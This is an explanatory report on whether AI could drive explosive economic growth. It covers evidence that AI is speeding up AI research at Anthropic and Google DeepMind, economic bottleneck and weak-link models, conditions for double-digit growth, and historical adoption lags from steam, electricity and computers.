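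Researchers can estimate λ/β from history by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if efficiency has grown faster than inputs, the conventional model predicts acceleration once AI does the research. But it also objects that research can't be divided neatly among any number of workers, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A million AI researchers may therefore achieve less than the historical ratio implies.

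Cunningham and colleagues find a ratio of about 1, since both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled every year. They estimate that the acceleration could sustain itself today, while people still do much of the research, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many tests of AI into one score.

They estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score actually raises productivity by about 9%. In February 2025, AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than a model from that month, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, productivity would have to rise more than ninefold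 over those 16 points.

Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold figure comes from employees' own impressions and is very likely too high; a twofold gain would imply only 4% per point. The threshold could also be too high, because one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, and research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated effect of 9% per point. The data do not clearly show whether AI research is already feeding on itself, and the effect per point has probably been rising.

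### Feedback across sectors, and the need for experiments

Advances in software alone may not be enough to make growth explosive, but advances in one kind of research can help another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors. Better AI software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

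*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, puts this more simply: every dollar the economy spends on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

Davidson and his co-authors find that tasks AI cannot yet do delay this result but do not prevent it, provided automation spreads quickly enough. This condition is hard to meet in research that depends on the physical world. If clinical trials take seven of the ten years needed to develop a drug, instant thinking would save at most three years, making drug development only 1.4 times as fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but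 with much larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics.

AI research needs experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If experiments are essential, extra AI researchers might mostly wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues say the available data are too limited to show how well researchers can substitute for computing power.

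Some improvements in algorithms may also work only at a large scale. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which AI's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A reaches T, better algorithms no longer help, and capability stays at T² until the developer gets more computing power.

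Beyond some point, more automation could even slow the growth of knowledge, as it does in a numerical simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In the paper's model, inventions come from combining existing ideas, and researchers choose how far apart those ideas are. AI makes ideas easier to combine and increases the amount of research, but it also leads researchers to choose ideas that are closer together. The result depends on the relationships the model assumes, so it mainly shows that more research need not mean faster progress.

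Feedback might still accelerate AI progress even if AI software reaches its limits. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts the odds that each source of feedback could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The more reliable kinds of feedback may be slower, however. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that software could improve itself within months, while other forms of feedback might take 5 to 20 years.

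### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

The most detailed evidence that AI is accelerating AI research concerns Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

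Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

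Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

Measures of programming output can overstate how much AI speeds up research. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research speed increased much less, though some of his colleagues disagree. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

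Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own work, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an October 2026 article on the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady pace. The company attributed its latest model's unusually strong results to more computing power and investment.

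A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The statements are hard to reconcile fully, though AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress if its help only made up for the growing difficulty of the work.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also be at different stages, since they use AI differently and measure progress on different indexes. The evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research in at least one leading company. The strongest versions of the argument require that acceleration to continue without more people and chips, which the evidence does not show.

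### From faster AI research to a faster economy

If AI improves twice as fast, it can reach a level in five years that would otherwise have taken ten. This brings forward any growth that depends on that level, but does not by itself make the growth larger. The economic effect also depends on which abilities improve.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, which makes such tasks easy for AI to practise. The quality of a business strategy or medical advice is much harder to check. AI could therefore solve famous problems in mathematics while most firms notice only gradual change.

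Epoch AI staff gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and found that the models could not yet replace them (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

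The gap could close suddenly if an AI system that was good only at improving software discovered a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with almost any job. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

AI companies also need the wider economy to pay for their research. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors provide most of the money they spend. Spending that starts at 0.5% of world output and triples every year would exceed world output within five years if the economy kept growing at 3%. Before then, either AI has to make the economy grow much faster, or spending on chips and researchers has to grow more slowly. If spending slows, AI research could keep accelerating only if better software made up for the slower growth in chips.

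## Bottlenecks that could hold growth down

Even if AI improves very quickly, the economy may not grow as fast. Most products take many tasks to produce, and a task that AI does not make cheaper can limit total output. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. For example, a hospital with a free and perfect diagnostic system could treat few extra patients without more nurses, beds and operating theatres.

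### When half of all tasks become free

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. If it is below 1, total output stays finite as long as any task remains scarce.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker doing each, and an elasticity of 0.5. In the standard equation for this case, total output depends on the average of 1/y, where y is the amount of each task that gets done:

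total output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y across all tasks)

At first y is 1 for every task, so total output is also 1. Then AI starts doing 50 of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/y falls to zero, which halves the average and so doubles output, even if the 50 workers who used to do them stay where they are and add nothing. If those workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these has two workers and its 1/y falls to 0.5. The average across all 100 tasks is then 0.25, and output is four times its original level.

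Better AI for the same 50 tasks cannot raise output beyond that. Most of the gain comes long before AI is perfect. If workers stay where they are, output rises to 1.8 times its original level when AI makes half of them ten times as productive, and to 1.98 times when it makes them a hundred times as productive.

The growth rate depends on how quickly the change happens. A fourfold gain spread over 10 years adds 14.9% a year, while the same gain over 30 years adds 4.7% a year. In both cases the extra growth ends once the 50 tasks are free. People who agree about what AI will eventually do can therefore still disagree about whether growth will reach double digits.

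*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives general versions of these calculations. If a share β of tasks becomes free and the elasticity is σ, output multiplies by (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay and by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move. The table uses elasticities of 0.5 and 0.3; Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
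|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. The figures for workers who move to other jobs are optimistic, because they are calculated as if an accountant who becomes a nurse were as good as any other nurse. They also leave out the extra buildings and equipment that the remaining tasks would need.

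### Spending moves to what stays expensive

When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheaper and people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them. Services where productivity rises slowly, such as teaching and nursing, take up a larger share. This is the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose the price of half the tasks falls by 99% compared with the other half. The cheaper tasks' share of total spending then drops from 50% to about 9%. Overall growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending. A sector growing 20% a year adds ten percentage points to overall growth when it makes up half of spending, but less than two points when it makes up 9%.

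Farming and manufacturing have already seen their productivity rise quickly while their share of GDP often fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

Computers are a recent example. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Falling prices have outweighed the growth in computing power. AI could reverse this if it let computers take over many new tasks, rather than do their existing ones more cheaply.

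### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation contributed to past US growth. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. Switching to a machine brings no immediate gain, because companies switch at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker doesn't.

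National accounts do not record which tasks companies have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks in each industry and label which were automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and companies have automated nearly 2% of the remaining tasks each year since. Jones and Tonetti also assumed that companies tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

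Jones and Tonetti found that machines became more productive at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. At that rate, a machine's productivity compared with a worker's doubles in about 19 years. They estimate that if companies had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for any new tasks, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been at least 87% lower, losing about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year.

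This result depends heavily on the AI tool's labels. If automation was half as fast as the tool estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The assumed elasticity matters less, since lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%.

The finding partly supports both sides. If automation produced most past growth, faster automation should bring faster growth. But decades of steady automation raised TFP by only 1.2% a year, because the tasks people still did held output back.

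Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of unlimited free software. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18% with an elasticity of 0.3.

The 18% figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%, even without new investment. The result is also sensitive to the elasticity, and at 0.75 output would more than triple even if nobody moved.

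In the second half of the paper, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, which happens only when machines take over the last weak links.

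Some tasks might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest, as examples, looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always needed people and workers stayed in their tasks, automating the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, or by 20 with an elasticity of 0.5. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people improved at the remaining 5%.

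The paper's projections are preliminary. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between such projections and those of AI companies to disagreement about weak links.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

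The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively and that explosive economic growth is possible in standard theory. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. Moll has bet money against growth of 15% by 2033.

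Growth of 4 to 5% a year would already be more than twice the usual rate in rich countries. Moll and Imas add that growth would probably take time to speed up, so later years would have to make up for a slow start. If output grew by 2% a year for the first five of 15 years, it would have to grow by 6.1% a year over the remaining ten to double, or by 25% a year to increase tenfold.

They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

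- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their income on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

### Automation across the whole economy

Automation has not yet spread far enough to meet the first condition. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the US central bank, finds that most companies use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small. New technologies usually take years to spread, so these findings are weak evidence about what AI will do in the 2030s.

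Physical work is a more lasting obstacle. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They do well at driving and warehouse work but can do little of a nurse's job. At current prices, they can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

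Much faster automation of office work could by itself bring growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth.

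How easily workers change jobs matters as much as how many tasks AI can do. Anthropic estimates that language models and robots together could affect about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. If AI and robots made 80% of all tasks free over 15 years and the elasticity were 0.3, the equations above imply that output would double with workers staying in their old tasks, adding 4.7% a year. If those workers all moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise tenfold, adding 16.6% a year. The same amount of automation could produce either Moll and Imas's baseline or the growth they consider extremely unlikely.

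### Human service, energy and materials

The Baumol effect makes the second condition hard to meet, because spending tends to move away from whatever becomes cheap. Moll and Imas suggest that people might spend more on relational goods, among other things. These are services that people value partly because another person provides them, such as care, teaching or live sport. Better AI would not remove this bottleneck, because customers want a person to provide the service.

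Nobody knows how much of the economy this preference could protect. People's current habits are a poor guide, because most people have never had to choose between a human teacher and a much cheaper AI that teaches equally well. People who insist on a human at today's prices may also change their minds if rising wages make human service several times as expensive.

Other work is hard to automate because jobs are more than lists of separate tasks. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) applies this argument, from the book *Messy Jobs* by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, to the British civil service. In March 2025, the prime minister said that officials should not spend time on tasks that AI could do as well and more quickly, and the technology secretary said the same week that the number of civil servants would fall. Job cuts do not follow from the prime minister's statement, because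 officials also settle disputes between interests, build trust and answer for decisions. Much of that work might remain even if AI drafted every document.

Energy and materials could become bottlenecks even if people wanted only automated products. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* named energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres as limits on growth. Power stations and robot factories also take years to build. Carollo and colleagues report that data centre construction has already raised the price of inputs such as memory chips.

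Construction times matter more the faster an economy grows. Suppose electricity use rises in line with output and a power station takes five years to build. An economy growing 3% a year needs to have stations under construction equal to about 16% of its existing capacity. At 30% a year, it needs to be building 2.7 times its existing capacity. Building faster or using less electricity per unit of output would reduce the amount under construction, but AI data centres and robots could raise electricity use per unit of output.

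### Customers for the extra output

AI could also reduce demand for what it produces. Workers tend to spend most of their income, while the owners of capital save a larger share of theirs. Suppose workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 50%. If the labour share fell from 60% to 45%, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, consumer spending would drop from 77% to 70% of national income. Investment would have to rise from 23% to 30% to keep total demand unchanged.

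Weak consumer demand could hold growth down, because companies invest when they expect to sell something. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, automation raises investment's share of output and shrinks the consumer market, which could make the return on AI innovation too low to support it. The rise in investment would on its own fit the case for explosive growth, in which extra output is invested in more chips and robots.

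Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, thinks displaced workers' lost spending could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. He suggests a public investment fund, like Alaska's, that gives everyone a stake in the growing income from capital. Because governments could counter weak demand in this way, it is a less fundamental limit than a shortage of energy or workers, though they would have to act before investment fell.

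### Cyber incidents and automated research

An economy made of weak links is also easier to damage. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system, and that breaking one essential link can be very costly.

Such attacks could do terrible harm without keeping growth low for long. To cut growth from 15% to 10% a year, they would have to permanently reduce output by a further 4.3% every year. A single loss of 5% would lower average growth over 15 years by only about 0.4 percentage points. Attacks could slow growth more if fear of them made banks, hospitals and power companies unwilling to use AI.

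Automated research has its own bottlenecks. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found no clear rise in patents per American researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. These measures lag behind research by years, and they would capture little of any progress in mathematics and programming, where AI can check its own work.

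Growth can reach double digits for a limited time without this condition. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks within ten years adds 14.9% a year even if technology does not improve further. Explosive research matters more for keeping growth high after the first wave of automation.

Requiring five conditions can also make fast growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions are not independent. AI that automated research could lead to cheaper robots and power stations, which would speed up automation elsewhere. If each condition had a 70% chance of being true, treating them as independent would give only a 17% chance that all five were true.

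### Whether the bottlenecks would last

The main reply to this argument is that AI may eventually do the bottleneck tasks too. Shenk contrasts two views of how hard that would be. The economist Daron Acemoglu separates easy tasks, in which success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. He expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks for the foreseeable future. Anton Korinek argues that tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep progressing to harder ones.

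Test results support Korinek's view more than labour-market evidence does. AI passes medical and legal licensing exams, which supposedly test hard tasks. Shenk suggests watching pay. If AI can do only easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' and teachers' wages hold up. If AI is also taking over hard tasks, pay gaps between occupations should narrow, but they had not begun to do so by May 2026.

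The Baumol effect also encourages further automation, because as spending concentrates on the tasks that people still do, a company can earn more by automating one of them. This gives companies an incentive to solve technical bottlenecks, but it doesn't remove customers' preference for human service.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects automation to happen earlier. The blogger expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of their scenarios that the post discusses. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do everything, so much of the disagreement is about when that will happen.

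Robots could remove many of the physical limits on growth by building power stations, factories and more robots. Anthropic estimates that robots will become cost-competitive with people for 10% of job tasks in 40 years if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. If AI made prices fall four times as fast, that would take about ten years. Even then, people would be cheaper for most physical work.

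Models that include bottlenecks can still produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu considered production bottlenecks among nine objections to explosive growth and found none of them decisive. Epoch AI's GATE model includes such bottlenecks, yet its growth accelerates long before AI can do everything.

GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because it uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, while their model uses 0.3. If 30% of tasks became free and all workers moved to the rest, output would rise to 2.4 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.6, but only 1.7 times with 0.3.

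Research on how easily machines substitute for workers gives some support to both values. One review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also reflect companies' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. All the estimates come from economies where machines could do only part of the work.

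## How long new technologies take to raise output

An adoption lag is the time between when a technology can do something and when it is widely used in production. If AI doubles output per person over 40 years instead of 15, it adds 1.7% a year instead of 4.7%. Steam engines, electricity and computers all took decades to make their largest contribution. Building data centres for AI has already raised US output, but economists disagree about whether using AI has had any visible effect.

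### Steam power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimates how much steam then added to the growth of British output per worker. He counts both the extra output of workers who have more steam power and the resources that cheaper steam power frees for other uses.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, so this added about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving added another 0.05 points a year.

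The table gives the total contribution in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed most to growth in output per worker between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Crafts's working paper puts the lag at about 80 years, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak at about 100 years after the patent. Even at its peak, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year, only about a third of the growth in output per worker, which averaged a little over 1% a year between 1831 and 1873 on Crafts's figures.

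Railways made up most of the peak. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years later. Stationary engines took more than a century to reach theirs. The lag is much shorter if we treat the railway as a new technology rather than as a late use of steam.

Early steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and many factories could use water wheels instead. In 1830 Britain had only 160,000 horsepower of steam power, equal to its water power. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The cost of one horsepower then fell to £13.40 a year by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

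Much of the delay before steam power raised output was the time engineers needed to make a better engine. AI is improving and getting cheaper far more quickly, so steam is a weak guide to how long AI will take to raise output.

Crafts's estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the advantages of concentrating factories in cities. He thinks these benefits were larger after 1850 than before. If so, the full effect of steam came even later than the table shows.

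### Electricity and computers

Electricity's delay had more to do with how factories worked. A steam-powered factory usually ran all its machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed little else. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

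According to Crafts, the economic historian Paul David found that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations opened. Thomas Edison's station in New York opened in 1882, which puts the boost in the 1920s.

Computers followed a similar path. The next table uses Crafts's figures for American businesses outside farming. The contribution of computers includes software and telecommunications equipment, as well as productivity growth in the industries that make all three.

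| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Contribution of computers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

The boom of the late 1990s came about 45 years after companies began selling computers in the early 1950s and about 25 years after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. Many of the boom's gains came from investments that companies had made in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*.

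*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) concludes that computers' contribution to productivity growth was already relatively large before 1995. They accounted for half of that growth between 1974 and 1990, but few people noticed because everything else was growing so slowly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers look slightly better than steam in Crafts's figures because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which adds up to about 0.2 points a year to their measured contribution.

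Lags seem to have become shorter, but three technologies are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. If AI's contribution peaked 25 years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the peak would come around 2047. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the peak would come around 2037. Large effects can come well before the peak, as they did with computers.

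### Why measured productivity can stall first

A company that buys a new technology usually has to make other changes before it benefits. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), distinguishes the cost of running an AI model from the cost of fitting it into a company's systems. The price of computing power has fallen steeply, but the cost of fitting AI into a company is often high and is hard to measure.

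Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten employees stop their usual work to reorganise the firm's data, redesign jobs and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90. In the third year the ten return to production, and output rises to 120. Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by 33%.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. During the two bad years, the ten employees were developing a better way of working, which is a valuable asset. National accounts record little of this work as investment, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later it looks higher than it is, because the firm benefits from an asset that does not appear in the accounts.

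The J-curve can explain a delay, but it is unlikely to keep a boom out of the statistics. Measured growth is too low only while unrecorded investment is rising as a share of output. For the statistics to understate growth by 2 percentage points a year for five years, that share would have to rise by about 10 percentage points.

Bottlenecks inside a company can also offset gains on single tasks. For example, programmers who write code faster may wait longer for someone to review it. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that such gains do not automatically show up in measured productivity, and that the investments that accompany them matter a great deal.

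Economists who accept the J-curve can still expect very large gains from AI. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that Brynjolfsson, for example, sees the potential for "massive" gains. Wells contrasts this with Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that it was difficult to arrive at very large gains given the tasks AI models were meant to perform. Acemoglu's doubt is about the size of the gains rather than how long they take.

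### Growth from building data centres

Building AI raises GDP before anyone uses it, because a new data centre counts as investment whether or not it ever makes money. But GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips and servers, US GDP rises by $40 million.

Soto and colleagues estimate that investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points without net imports of computers and parts, which subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Both totals probably overstate AI's part, because they include ordinary software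 and office computers.

Estimates that ignore imports can make AI's contribution to growth look much larger than it is. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment made up 50.2% of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Soto and colleagues' figure for the first quarter is about 35%. The two figures cover different periods and somewhat different goods, but AI-related imports are clearly large. Axios reports that they made up 23% of all US imports in 2025.

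Imports of AI equipment may continue for a long time. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that each new generation of this equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies benefit from the improvements only if they keep buying new equipment.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment and consumer spending both contributed. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that the first estimate put growth at 3.4%, with investment in computers and related equipment rising at a rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%.

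Some AI investment may replace other investment. Rainey attributes a 3.3% fall in home building to competition from data centres. Investment in other business equipment has also been weak, and an analyst quoted in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) calls the decline "worryingly broad-based". But weak investment elsewhere could have other causes, in which case AI spending would have supported the economy without displacing it.

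Construction raises growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If spending on data centres goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about one point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports, but adds nothing further if it then stays at 2%. The present boom, much of which relies on borrowed money, therefore cannot keep growth high for long unless people use the data centres to produce more.

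Investment in British railways came before most of the efficiency gains. Between 1830 and 1850, more railway capital added 0.14 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, while more efficient running added only 0.02. From 1850 to 1870, capital added 0.12 points a year and efficiency added 0.14. Heavy investment with little gain in efficiency is therefore a normal early stage, though it does not guarantee that the gains will come.

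### How much companies use AI

About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries at about the same time, 69% of businesses reported using it, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The wording of the question and the choice of firms probably explain part of the gap. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Most firms are small, and larger firms are generally more likely to use AI.

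The surveys agree more on how little most firms use AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

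AI has a limited effect on the whole economy when workers use it for only a small part of their work, even if it works very well. Suppose a fifth of all workers use AI for a tenth of their work and do that part twice as fast. Each of them saves 5% of their time, and the whole workforce saves 1%. If this use built up over three years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

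### Productivity figures for 2026

An effect of that size is very hard to detect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It revised this to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a revision as large as the effect in the example. For the third quarter alone, BLS raised its estimate from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

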